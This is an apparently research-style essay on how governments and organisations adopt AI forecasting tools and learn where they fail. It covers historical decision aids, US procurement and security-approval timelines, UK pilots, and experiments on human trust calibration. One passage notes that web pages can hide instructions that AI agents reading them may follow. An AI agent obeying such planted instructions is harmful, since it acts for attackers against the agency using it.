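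It is unclear how much accuracy the agencies were giving up. The popular claim that superforecasters beat analysts with access to classified information by 30% rests on a comparison covering 139 questions, in which the project's forecasts had about 35% less error than the classified market. As a commenter named Oliver pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum, those forecasts combined the answers of a much larger group of volunteers, only some of whom were superforecasters. The result is good evidence for the tournament's methods but weak evidence about ordinary intelligence reports, because the forecasts were compared with a market.

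*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 reports with the classified market's forecasts on the same questions, and found the market more accurate. But the reports expressed their forecasts in words, so other experienced analysts had to translate them into probabilities. If a translator misread "likely", the error counted against the report. The psychologist David Mandel disputed the conclusion in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. The market was probably somewhat more accurate than the reports, but it is hard to tell by how much.

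When Samotin and colleagues asked how such projects could become permanent, 60% of the interviewees mentioned bureaucratic obstacles, 56% mentioned decision makers' lack of interest, and 48% thought people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Most interviewees had some connection to forecasting projects, so they may have been too kind to the tools, but their accounts are still informative. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the agencies, took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system wasn't their job, and the money ran out in 2020. One interviewee said, "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Another suspected that middle managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes.

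Only 8% complained that the tools were hard to use, and another 8% that they were opaque. This suggests that a friendly interface and well-explained answers may not be enough to win officials over, although more people might have made these complaints if more had used the tools. One interviewee did say that readers struggled with a bare probability, and a language model can easily add the reasons behind it.

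Outside groups are still campaigning for adoption. *Intelligence After Next*, a paper by Stratman, Patel and Scannell of the research organisation MITRE, and *Collaborative Intelligence*, a December 2024 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, both urge the agencies to use a crowd forecasting platform. By the time the memo appeared, the first market had run for ten years and closed, which is more lead time than most advocates of early deployment ask for.

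### Weather forecasts

Weather services adopted computer forecasts much more readily. In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney used ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate the next day's weather patterns from equations for the movement of air. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. Even so, Sweden had routine computer forecasts by the end of 1954 and the United States by 1955. The early American forecasts were often worse than those that experienced forecasters drew by hand, and they took about three more years to become reliably useful.

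Weather services adopted computer forecasting while it was still weak, and it improved in use. Forecasters received the computer's chart alongside their own and could overrule it, so a bad chart did limited damage. The next day they learned which chart had been right. The services also had to publish a forecast every day, so they always had a use for any improvement.

Probability forecasts took longer to be adopted. A few meteorologists tried giving the chance of rain as a number around 1920, but the US Weather Bureau didn't do so nationwide until 1965. By then it could grade these forecasts with what we now call the Brier score, which Glenn Brier, who worked there, had proposed in 1950. The score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 if it rains, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it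 stays dry. Later checks showed that forecasters were very well calibrated. When they gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time.

### Credit scoring

Credit scoring is the most instructive success, because a credit score is the kind of formula that Meehl studied. It uses a few facts about an applicant to predict whether they will repay. The economist David Durand showed in 1941 that statistics from past loans could help separate good borrowers from bad ones. In 1958 Bill Fair and Earl Isaac, whose company now produces the FICO score, wrote to the fifty largest American lenders offering to explain the idea, but only one replied.

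Lenders changed their minds about credit-scoring formulas mostly because of the volume of applications. Banks that issued credit cards in the 1960s and 1970s received far more than their staff could read, and a formula was cheap. According to some accounts, formulas also cut defaults by half or more, but lenders rarely ran controlled comparisons like the ones Meehl collected. They also couldn't see all of a formula's mistakes, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

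Official backing came in the 1970s, when US rules against discrimination in lending recognised statistically sound scoring systems. Lenders could cite those rules if a rejected applicant complained. Mortgage lenders mostly did not use scores until 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American home loans, encouraged them to. The first commercial system came about 17 years after Durand's study. Scoring became routine for credit cards about 30 years after the study and standard for mortgages after over 50.

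### Were the ignored aids less useful than they looked?

Perhaps professionals ignored some of these aids because they weren't much use. A more accurate forecast isn't always more useful, as a simple model from meteorology shows. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth taking if the probability of the bad event is above C/L. If salting a road costs £10,000 and prevents £50,000 of accidents if the road ices over, the council should salt it whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. Replacing a forecast of 30% with a much better one of 60% wouldn't change the council's decision.

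One of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed argued similarly that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This is sometimes true. If it makes sense to evacuate an embassy once the risk of an attack reaches 5%, both numbers justify evacuation, but if the threshold is 30%, only the higher one does. A forecast for one minister has only one threshold to cross, whereas weather forecasts reach millions of people with different thresholds, so almost any improvement will change what some of them do.

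For the abdominal pain program, this explanation is largely right. Hospitals could get over half of the benefit from a paper form, and the program lost its accuracy when it was moved to Scotland. The explanation is partly right for the prediction market, whose advantage over ordinary reports is uncertain and which often covered questions other than the ones officials cared about. One interviewee thought the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". But Samotin and colleagues cite experiments in which small differences in probability did influence the decisions of national security professionals.

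This explanation fits Meehl's formulas poorly. They were cheap, and over a hundred studies found them at least as good as the professionals. Banks made a lot of money from the same method, so something about the banks must have been different.

### What the successful aids had in common

The table compares the conditions that each aid met. The entries are rough judgements.

| Aid | Wait for feedback | Who is blamed for errors | Fit with existing work | Threat to professionals | Organisation with a duty to use it |
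|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical formulas | Months or never | Individual clinician | Poor | High | Rarely |
| Abdominal pain program | Days | Individual doctor | Poor on a busy ward | Moderate | No |
| MYCIN | Days | Individual doctor | Poor | Moderate | No |
| Intelligence prediction market | Weeks to years | Individual analyst | Poor | High | No |
| Computer weather forecasts | A day | Weather service | Good | Low | Yes |
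| Credit scoring | Months to years | Lender as a whole | Good where volumes were high | High | Yes, eventually |

Fast feedback helped the weather services, but it wasn't enough for the abdominal pain program, whose users usually learned the true diagnosis within days. Lenders waited far longer for feedback and adopted scoring anyway. A threat to professional standing didn't always prevent adoption either. Loan officers had at least as much to lose as psychologists did, but they couldn't stop their employers from buying a formula. The other three columns match the outcomes well. With only six cases, we can't say which of those three factors matters most, and they may share a cause.

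My best guess at that cause would be who gets judged on averages.

 

Recht's point about scoring on average applies to people as well as to formulas. A bank with 100,000 loans doesn't much care which ones go bad. If a formula cuts the default rate from 4% to 3%, the bank avoids 1,000 bad loans, and nobody has to answer for each of the 3,000 that remain. A surgeon who follows a computer's advice and misses one burst appendix has to explain the mistake to the patient's family and perhaps a court. A method that is right slightly more often is therefore worth less to the surgeon than to the bank. An organisation that gains from a better average also tends to fit the aid into its procedures and require its staff to use it.

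### Which group rare policy decisions belong to

Epistemic AI for rare policy decisions looks most like the intelligence agencies' prediction market. A government might decide only once whether to halt the training of a dangerous AI system. Feedback on the forecast could take years or never come, and the minister would personally take the blame for a wrong decision. Few governments have an office whose job is to make sure anyone consults such a forecast.

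These decisions also fail most of the conditions behind Meehl's result. The possible outcomes are open-ended, and there are too few similar past cases to average over. Language models relax one condition, since they can read reports and transcripts that earlier formulas could not use. We should still be less confident that an AI forecaster beats a good adviser on such questions than that a credit score beats a loan officer.

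AI removes most of the obstacles that stopped MYCIN. It runs on ordinary computers, accepts ordinary language and can read documents that an office already has. But better software doesn't solve the market's main problems, which were a lack of interested decision makers and of anyone responsible for it.

Investment funds and AI companies already have a profit motive to adopt good forecasters, and they are more like the lenders that use credit scoring. A fund makes thousands of similar bets, and an AI company chooses among many experiments and often sees the results within days. But the habits they develop in these decisions may not transfer to their rarest and most serious ones.

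For governments, who owns the tool may therefore matter more than when it is first deployed. The classified market had a ten-year head start, but agencies came to rely on it very little. One interviewee thought the agencies had tried too soon, before Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* had made the methods respectable. The early weather models were also weak, but their users had to produce a forecast every day.

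A government could create a similar duty. Samotin and colleagues asked whether analysts should have to mention the crowd's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it, and 60% of the interviewees were in favour. Analysts would still make the final judgment, and those with a good reason to depart from the forecast could record it. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality, or resent it enough to undermine the tool. They could be right, but analysts have already had ten years in which using the forecasts was voluntary.

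## The steps between buying a tool and using it in decisions

Before a government can require its analysts to consult an AI forecaster, it has to get one onto their computers, which may take years. To use a forecaster in the briefings its leaders read before they choose a policy, a US federal department needs money, a contract, permission from its security officials, access to internal data and trained staff. Someone then has to decide where the forecasts appear in the briefings and who is responsible for bad ones. Published data show how long the first three steps take, but there is hardly any data on the others.

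### Money and a contract

The federal budget process starts a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). If a department decides in January 2027 that it wants an AI forecasting tool, it is too late to request money for the fiscal year that begins that October, so the ordinary process would fund the tool from October 2028. Its staff would have to describe in spring 2027 what AI they will need a year and a half later.

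A central fund for technology projects can shorten the wait. It has backed more than 60 projects, including an $18.2 million one to bring generative AI into the State Department's diplomacy. But applicants must write detailed plans covering several years and generally have to repay the money. The Pentagon has a further problem because its budget separates research, procurement and maintenance, and software under constant development seems to need all three. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief that argues for faster adoption, reports that this separation routinely delays software purchases by months.

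An office might be able to buy a forecaster without going through the budget process. At $8 each, the price of Alexander's question, a thousand questions would cost $8,000, which the office could probably find in its existing budget. The long wait matters more for tools that need custom work, such as connecting a model to the department's own files.

The next step is a contract. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, measured the time from asking for bids to signing for Defense Department awards above $250,000. The median was 21 days for an order under an existing contract and 97 days for a new standalone one. Awards of $50 million or more took 255 days in 2022, up from 185 in 2019. These figures leave out the planning before the department asks for bids. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that, according to leaders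 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, an ordinary contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals. The leaders were probably describing slow cases, so both sets of figures may be right.

The faster kind of contract has drawbacks. The second audit looked closely at 13 AI purchases. In one, officials at the federal disaster agency wanted a tool to help communities plan for natural disasters. A new contract would have made them miss their deadlines, so they used an existing one, but its terms didn't let them require the supplier to keep testing the tool after the award. Another team at the agency hadn't secured the right to share its model's output, so it couldn't pass damage assessments to state and federal partners. A department that rushed to buy a forecasting tool could also find that it can't make the supplier test the tool or show the tool's record to anyone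 else.

### Security authorisation

Before a federal agency can use an AI system, a senior official must sign an "authorization to operate", accepting the security risk on the agency's behalf. The average wait is 210 days, according to an Agriculture Department official quoted in MeriTalk's *OMB, NIST Push Changes to Speed ATO Approvals Across Agencies*. The official said the department had completed the process in as little as two months.

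That average is hard to check. For *Outpaced*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) searched public and internal government sources for baseline data on these waits and found none. People also measure the waits from different starting points. ExecutiveGov reports that a Marine Corps official approves applications within 24 hours, but that presumably counts only from when the finished paperwork arrives. By contrast, a cybersecurity firm reviewed 20 of its own projects and found that some took up to 36 months. More than half of the 20 lost time because people couldn't get the passwords or permissions they needed to start.

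For cloud software, a programme called FedRAMP does one shared security assessment so that each agency doesn't have to repeat it. GSA (2025), which runs the programme, says approval used to take over a year on average and now takes about five weeks. But FedRAMP (2025) describes five weeks as the typical time for its review, so the figure doesn't include the supplier's preparation.

ChatGPT Enterprise shows how much difference that can make. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced a fast track for conversational AI products that could meet the requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on FedRAMP's priority list and due to reach the lowest security level by early November. On April 27, eight months after the fast track opened, OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the next level up, Moderate.

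The agency's own authorisation covers the software and the people and procedures around it. Carroll explains that an agency needs a new authorisation to use the same program for a different mission, so clearing a chatbot to draft letters doesn't clear it to advise on sanctions. Major changes to the software typically trigger a reassessment too, so a tool whose underlying model changes every few months could need frequent reassessment. FedRAMP is testing a lighter procedure for such changes.

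An AI forecaster may also be harder to approve than a chatbot, because it sends AI agents to read the web. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them. The America First Policy Institute reports that some agencies have delayed or dropped such agents because no authoritative security guidance exists.

Some of the delay comes from the incentives of the official who signs off on a tool. That official is held responsible for security breaches but not for the harm caused by waiting. MeriTalk reported that an official at the White House budget office told a conference that in these reviews "nobody ever says no, but nobody ever says 'yes.'"

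### From access to use

Access to internal data often depends on another security decision. According to Carroll, software that handles the most sensitive intelligence needs a separate authorisation from the intelligence agencies. A department could start with public sources and add its own files later, but until then it would be testing the forecaster without the information its analysts have.

The time it takes to give forecasts a regular place in briefings varies widely. A minister's office could add a line to its briefing template in an afternoon, but the intelligence agencies' prediction market ran for ten years without its forecasts becoming a regular part of briefings.

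The rule on errors is also a choice, and current US rules may exempt an AI forecaster from the strictest requirements. Agencies have to document testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" AI. Since 2025, that has meant AI whose output is "the principal basis" for an important outcome, while the earlier definition also covered AI that "significantly influenced" one. Brookings found that agencies removed 32 uses from the stricter category after the change, over half of them because the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

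A forecast that an official weighs alongside other advice would rarely be the principal basis for a decision either. The department could therefore use it in a major decision without documenting how it was tested. The official would still take the blame if the forecast was wrong, and would have little evidence that relying on it had been reasonable.

### How long the steps take together

Some steps must happen in order. The department needs money before it can sign a contract, and authorisation before it can use the tool. But the supplier can go through FedRAMP before any agency buys its product, and the department can train staff and redesign its briefings during the security review.

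| Step | Documented duration | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Starts 18 months before the fiscal year | Planning the contract |
| Contract | Median of 21 days for an order, 97 for a new contract; sometimes 2 years | Shared cloud review |
| Security authorisation | Reported average of 210 days; some projects take 3 years | Training and briefing design |
| Internal data | No reliable figure | Security authorisation |
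| Staff training | No reliable figure | Almost everything |
| Place in briefings | No reliable figure | Almost everything |
| Rule on errors | No reliable figure | Almost everything |

A department with spare money could place an order in 21 days and get authorisation in two months, so its staff could log in after about three months. A department that had to wait 18 months for a budget, 97 days for a contract and 210 days for authorisation would need about 28 months. These totals mix medians, averages and best cases from different agencies, so they are only a rough guide. If the critical period began in January 2030, the slow department would have to start by about September 2027, while the fast one could wait until October 2029. In both cases, staff would get access just as the critical period began, with no time beforehand to learn where the tool fails.

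The administrative steps are a weaker reason to deploy early than their length suggests, because a determined government can shorten most of them, whereas nobody can shorten the wait for next year's election. The head of cybersecurity at NIST, the US standards agency, told the same audience as the budget official that authorisation can be very quick when the need is pressing.

### What US agencies have adopted

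For its April 2026 study, Brookings combined the lists of AI uses that agencies published from 2023 to 2025 with federal job advertisements, White House budget office memos and public submissions on AI regulation. It also interviewed current and former government technologists from eight agencies.

In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024 and about five times as many as in 2023. Five large agencies accounted for over half of them. Large agencies listed an average of 211 uses each, compared with five for agencies with fewer than 1,000 staff.

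These counts are a better measure of whether agencies have AI than of how deeply they use it. Each agency decides what to list, and some listed ordinary statistical software, occasionally more than once. Clearer reporting instructions probably explain part of the growth. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, so the lists leave out many of the offices that matter most in a crisis.

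Nearly 60% of projects with a reported stage were still pilots or had not reached deployment. Projects may be getting stuck, but the number of entries also grew by 69%, so at least 41% were new that year. We would expect many new projects to be at an early stage. Tracking the same projects for several years would show which explanation is right, but the combined lists often lack the identifiers needed to do this.

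More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing their risks. Some agencies may have tested their systems without reporting the tests, but other agencies can't learn from tests they don't know about, and the public can't tell which agencies are careful.

### Office chores and tools that inform decisions

Most of this activity has little bearing on epistemic AI. Many of the listed uses speed up office work, and many of the more consequential ones concern individual cases, such as benefit claims and police investigations. An agency can adopt a lot of AI for these purposes without ever asking for a forecast of what a new law would do.

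The UK government has published results for office chores and for a tool that informs policy. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* describes giving 20,000 officials licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant to help with chores. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, says they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the experiment, published its own evaluation of a three-month pilot with 1,000 licences. That report, *DBT Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation*, says about 70% of the licences went to volunteers, so the users were probably keener than average. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the department still found no evidence that they became more productive, although most saved time.

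Consult, a program built by the UK government, is closer to epistemic AI. It sorts the public's replies to policy proposals into themes. PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) reports that in Consult's first live use, for the Scottish Government, staff also reviewed all 2,000 replies by hand. This was close to a shadow deployment. The differences between Consult's results and the staff's had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked.

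About five months after reports of that test, the government announced that Consult had also sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry and helped speed up its decision to abolish the water regulator, Ofwat. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results.

The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the AI program Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult because it could match either group when they disagreed. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which rates how well two sets of labels match on a scale from 0 to 1. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored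 0.74 against each other. By this measure, Consult still did at least as well as the experts, but its lead was much smaller.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* describes testing a similar tool in two stages. The department first compared the tool's output with human analysis in a blind test, then let staff see and correct the output in a live consultation. The blind stage matters because people who see a machine's answer first may simply accept it.

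These pilots show that a government can move from a careful test to a politically important use within months. But the government built Consult itself, so it didn't have to choose an outside supplier. Anyone who doubts how Consult sorted a reply can also read the reply, whereas officials can't check a forecast about 2030 that way. Consult took over a tedious job and left policy judgements to officials, so it threatened few people's standing and probably met less resistance than a forecasting tool would.

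British officials also had an in-house writing assistant, called Redbox. Over 5,000 of them used it at its peak, but the government stopped developing it after suppliers began to offer similar tools.

### The risk of adopting in a hurry

A government that avoids AI now may end up adopting it too fast later. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the causes of slow adoption in the US government will mostly persist. They include a shortage of technical staff, old computer systems and officials who gain little from trying something new. Meanwhile, companies earn money and experience from AI that help them use the next generation of it, so the government falls further behind.

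Then a crisis or a highly visible failure makes the government want AI urgently, and agencies cut corners on security and testing. By then the models are more capable and act more independently, so a mistake does more damage. There may also be fewer companies to buy from, leaving the government with less bargaining power. Vaintrob concludes that gradual adoption is much safer.

This is a reason to start early even if a government could complete every step in a few weeks, because the steps it would skip under time pressure include the safeguards. But Vaintrob offers little evidence that gradual adoption is safer. The disaster agency's purchase offers the argument a little support, since officials short of time gave up the right to demand further testing. However, it is only one case, and it didn't happen in an emergency.

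The main objection to early adoption is that it makes the government dependent on AI companies. If a ministry's daily work runs on a company's models, any law that restricts those models also disrupts the ministry, so its leaders may hesitate to pass one. Vaintrob takes this danger seriously, but replies that the companies would have even more influence over a government with no experts of its own, or with only one supplier. She thinks a government without AI would regulate the industry badly or leave it to regulate itself. She also suggests separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it.

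The reply is a stronger argument against never adopting AI than against waiting a few years. It also depends on agencies building expertise as they adopt, and the evidence for that is mixed. Brookings found that outside contractors were involved in 72% of deployed AI uses and about half of those at earlier stages, counting only uses for which agencies reported who did the work. Agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, or they may still need contractors to get prototypes into service.

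The US government has sometimes been willing to act against a company whose AI it uses. The Pentagon reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in its attack on Venezuela, yet in early 2026 it designated the company a "supply chain risk" after a public dispute over surveillance, autonomous weapons and alleged political bias. Because the Pentagon was objecting partly to limits on how it could use AI, the episode is weak evidence of whether it would accept new limits for the sake of safety. But it does show that a supplier can quickly lose favour over a political dispute, which could force a department to start again with another one.

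Vaintrob also recommends preparing for a possible rush. Teams of AI experts could be ready to join agencies at short notice, and developers could build tools that agencies can deploy quickly. This would cut the lead time without requiring anyone to rely on a weak tool in the meantime.

### AI companies

AI companies can skip most of these steps. They don't have to ask a legislature for money or invite bids for a model they made themselves, and they can use it before the public has access. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing a securities filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. That increase took six months, and a federal agency waits three times that long for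 its budget.

These figures cover code and research, not decisions such as when to release a model, how much to spend on safety or whether to pause a dangerous project. There is little public evidence on whether executives use AI for those decisions. People who work with these models all day probably ask them about strategy sometimes, but that doesn't mean they rely on the answers.

Programmers can test code within minutes, so the companies' success with code is also weak evidence that they know when to trust AI on these larger questions. A company could make its practice much easier to judge by publishing, some time after each release, the AI forecasts its leaders saw beforehand and how they responded.

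## How organisations learn where a tool fails

Staff who have access to an AI forecaster still have to learn when to believe it. They learn this mostly by using it and noticing when it is wrong, so how long this takes depends on how often they use it and how soon they find out the right answer. An office that asks many questions and soon learns the right answers might need only weeks. A small team that advises on rare decisions with slow outcomes could use a forecaster for decades without encountering some of its important flaws.

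### Relying too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" to mean relying on a machine too much and "disuse" to mean neglecting one that is reliable. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

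Calibrated reliance avoids both mistakes, but it requires more than the right average level of trust. Suppose a forecaster is right on 95% of questions about elections and 60% of questions about new technology, and an office asks equal numbers of each. An analyst who gives every answer 77.5% trust has the right average, but trusts the election forecasts too little and the technology forecasts too much. To do better, the analyst has to know which kinds of question the forecaster is more likely to get wrong.

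Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. People may follow bad advice, or overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning of it. Omissions are especially hard to learn from because missing warnings usually aren't recorded.

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance but may be at least as common. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people passed up useful help from an AI on 3.9% of opportunities and let it mislead them on 1.7%. Which mistake is worse depends on the stakes. Accepting one bad forecast in a crisis could do far more harm than missing an improvement to a routine one.

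### From an error to a changed habit

For an organisation to learn from a tool's mistake, someone has to use the tool in a case where it fails, notice the error and work out the cause. The organisation then has to turn the finding into a rule that staff know and follow.

A forecasting tool might treat newly announced policies as if they were already in force, and so overestimate how much money a new tax will raise by June. An analyst can't see that the forecast was too high until June, and must then trace the error to the announcement, even though a weak economy would explain it equally well. Colleagues then have to hear about the error, agree to check whether policies are in force, and remember to do so six months later.

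Losses at each step compound. If noticing an error, diagnosing it, sharing the diagnosis and changing habits each succeed half the time, only one error in 16 changes what people do. The real rates are unknown and surely differ between offices, but an organisation that is weak at any one step will learn little, however good it is at the others.

### How many uses it takes to meet a failure

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of uses, the probability of meeting it at least once in n uses is:

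1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs with probability p on each use, the probability of not meeting it in n uses is (1 − p)^n. An organisation therefore needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) uses, or roughly 3/p, for a 95% chance of meeting the failure at least once. For a failure that occurs once in 200 uses, that is about 600 uses.

A team that consults the forecaster once for each of its ten major decisions a year has only a 5% chance of encountering this failure in a given year. The table compares this team with one that asks 5,000 routine questions a year. Each row gives the number of uses needed for a 95% chance of encountering the failure.

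| Goal | Uses | At 10 a year | At 5,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the failure once | 598 | 60 years | 6 weeks |
| Meet it three times, enough to suspect a pattern | about 1,260 | 126 years | 13 weeks |
| Notice it once, if staff notice half of all cases | 1,197 | 120 years | 12 weeks |
| Notice it once, if staff notice a tenth of all cases | 5,990 | 600 years | 14 months |

The busy team could learn where the tool fails and tell the other team. This should work for failures that affect both teams, such as misread tables, out-of-date sources or answers that change with the wording of the question. But the formula assumes that every question is equally likely to trigger the failure, and major decisions involve unusual questions.

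Suppose the forecaster goes wrong on one in ten conditional questions, such as what would happen if the government regulated AI, and only one in 1,000 of the busy team's questions is conditional. That team would need about 30,000 uses to encounter the failure, which would take six years. If all of the small team's questions are conditional, it would need 29 uses, which would take about three years. The small team would encounter the failure first, but it might never know, because nobody sees what would have happened under the option that the government rejected.

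A small team can also ask the forecaster more questions. A decision about regulation depends on many smaller questions, such as whether a bill will pass this month or a company will release its next model by spring. Asking sixty of these per decision would give the team 600 uses a year, for less than $5,000 at the price Alexander paid. The team would learn many of the outcomes within weeks. This is probably the cheapest remedy, although it doesn't test how well the forecaster combines small answers into a large judgement.

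### Noticing that the tool is wrong

People can learn within minutes to judge when a tool is right if they get immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots on a screen while an AI guessed which colour was more common and gave its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right, then immediately saw the answer. When the AI was overconfident, their judgements were correct 55% of the time in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87% of the time in the last ten. The typical session took nine minutes.

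Li and Steyvers describe the learning with this equation:

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1 − c))

Here c is the confidence the AI reports, and v is how likely the user thinks the AI is to be right. The user's general trust in the AI is b, and w is how much weight the user gives to its reported confidence. Someone with b = −1 and w = 1 treats a reported 90% as about 77%. People adjusted b and w as they saw results. They had more trouble when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that version, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the others.

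The task was unusually easy to learn, because a perfect user could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from its confidence alone. Few real forecasters are that predictable, but the experiment shows that 50 uses can be enough to learn a simple pattern when the answers arrive immediately.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people aren't given the answers. Students answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of. The table shows how often students gave in.

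| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference to students' behaviour. Those who never saw the answers seemed unable to tell a model that was always right from one that was always wrong. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible, so this is a harsher test than ordinary use.

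A good record can also mislead people. After seeing the model get four answers right, 67% of these students abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had learned that the model was reliable but had no way of knowing where it would fail.

Fluency makes errors harder to spot. A broken spreadsheet often gives an absurd number, while a language model can support a wrong answer with the same clear prose and plausible reasons as a right one. Jones and colleagues also had some students read a single line stating the model's answer, with no argument. Of these students, 17% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

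Expertise gives people some protection against a tool's mistakes. In two earlier experiments, 251 students first discussed with a model a question they felt sure of. When the model disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 84% of the time if it was true and 57% if it was false. On questions they felt unsure about, they were as likely to accept a false answer as a true one. An analyst may therefore catch a forecaster's mistakes on familiar subjects but miss them on unfamiliar ones, where the analyst needs the most help.

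People can also catch errors without waiting for an outcome if they can see the relevant evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people who used an AI to check legal requirements caught most of its mistakes, and generally did better than people alone or the AI alone. A policy analyst could similarly check whether an AI forecaster has quoted a report correctly, but not whether its forecast of 20% should have been 40%.

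Much of the work in government gets feedback only after a delay. An office that asks 100 questions a month about events a year away will collect 1,200 forecasts before it sees the first result. If the forecaster has a serious flaw, it may affect all 1,200.

Nor do people always change their minds when results do come in. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each answer they learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how accurate it would be in future. In 67% of cases their estimate didn't change at all. The researchers compared the changes with a standard rule for learning from evidence:

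new estimate = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the user's first estimate, c and f are the numbers of correct and wrong answers since then, and S is the number of past cases that the first estimate counts as. A user who starts at 80% with S = 10 should drop to 73% after one wrong answer. On average, people changed their estimates by about half as much as the rule recommends. Those who changed their estimates at all did so by about the right amount, but this comparison makes people look better at updating than they were because it excludes everyone whose estimate stayed the same. Some people may have changed their minds slightly and rounded to the same number. In a much smaller test, *CRiDiT* (2026) found that users left their trust unchanged on 16 of the 25 occasions when a system got worse, and that a fixed warning on the screen had almost no effect by itself.

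### Working out the pattern

Knowing that a forecaster made a mistake is of limited use until someone works out when it will happen again. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people form a mental model of an AI's errors, meaning their idea of where it succeeds and fails. Online workers had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also ignore Marvin and have the computer work out the answer, for no reward. If Marvin is right with probability q, accepting its advice earns an average of 4q − 16(1 − q) cents, which is positive only when q is above 80%.

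Workers learned simple patterns well. In one version, Marvin failed only on small circles. One worker first decided that small red circles were the problem, then lost money on small blue ones, and worked out after about 45 rounds that colour didn't matter. Performance fell when the pattern had two parts, such as red squares and small circles, and generally also when the objects had more features.

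The workers barely learned a messier pattern, in which Marvin failed on 85% of one type of object and 15% of everything else. The share of workers making the best choice stayed near half. The payments may explain part of this, because accepting Marvin's answer on the objects it usually got right earned only 1 cent on average, so workers lost little by refusing. But the researchers discarded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably made learning look easier than it is.

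Language models usually fail on some questions of a given type, succeed on others, and make occasional mistakes almost anywhere. An office will therefore struggle to find a simple rule for where they fail.

People may also respond more to how many errors a tool makes than to where it makes them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. The participants then bid for the AI's help with tasks that paid 50 cents each. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

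If the same failure rates had continued, the AI's help would have been worth 45 cents to participants who saw one failure and 25 cents to those who saw five. Those who saw five failures bid only 6 cents less than those who saw one, rather than 20 cents less. Self-doubt may explain part of the gap, since participants had to write the instructions for the AI themselves.

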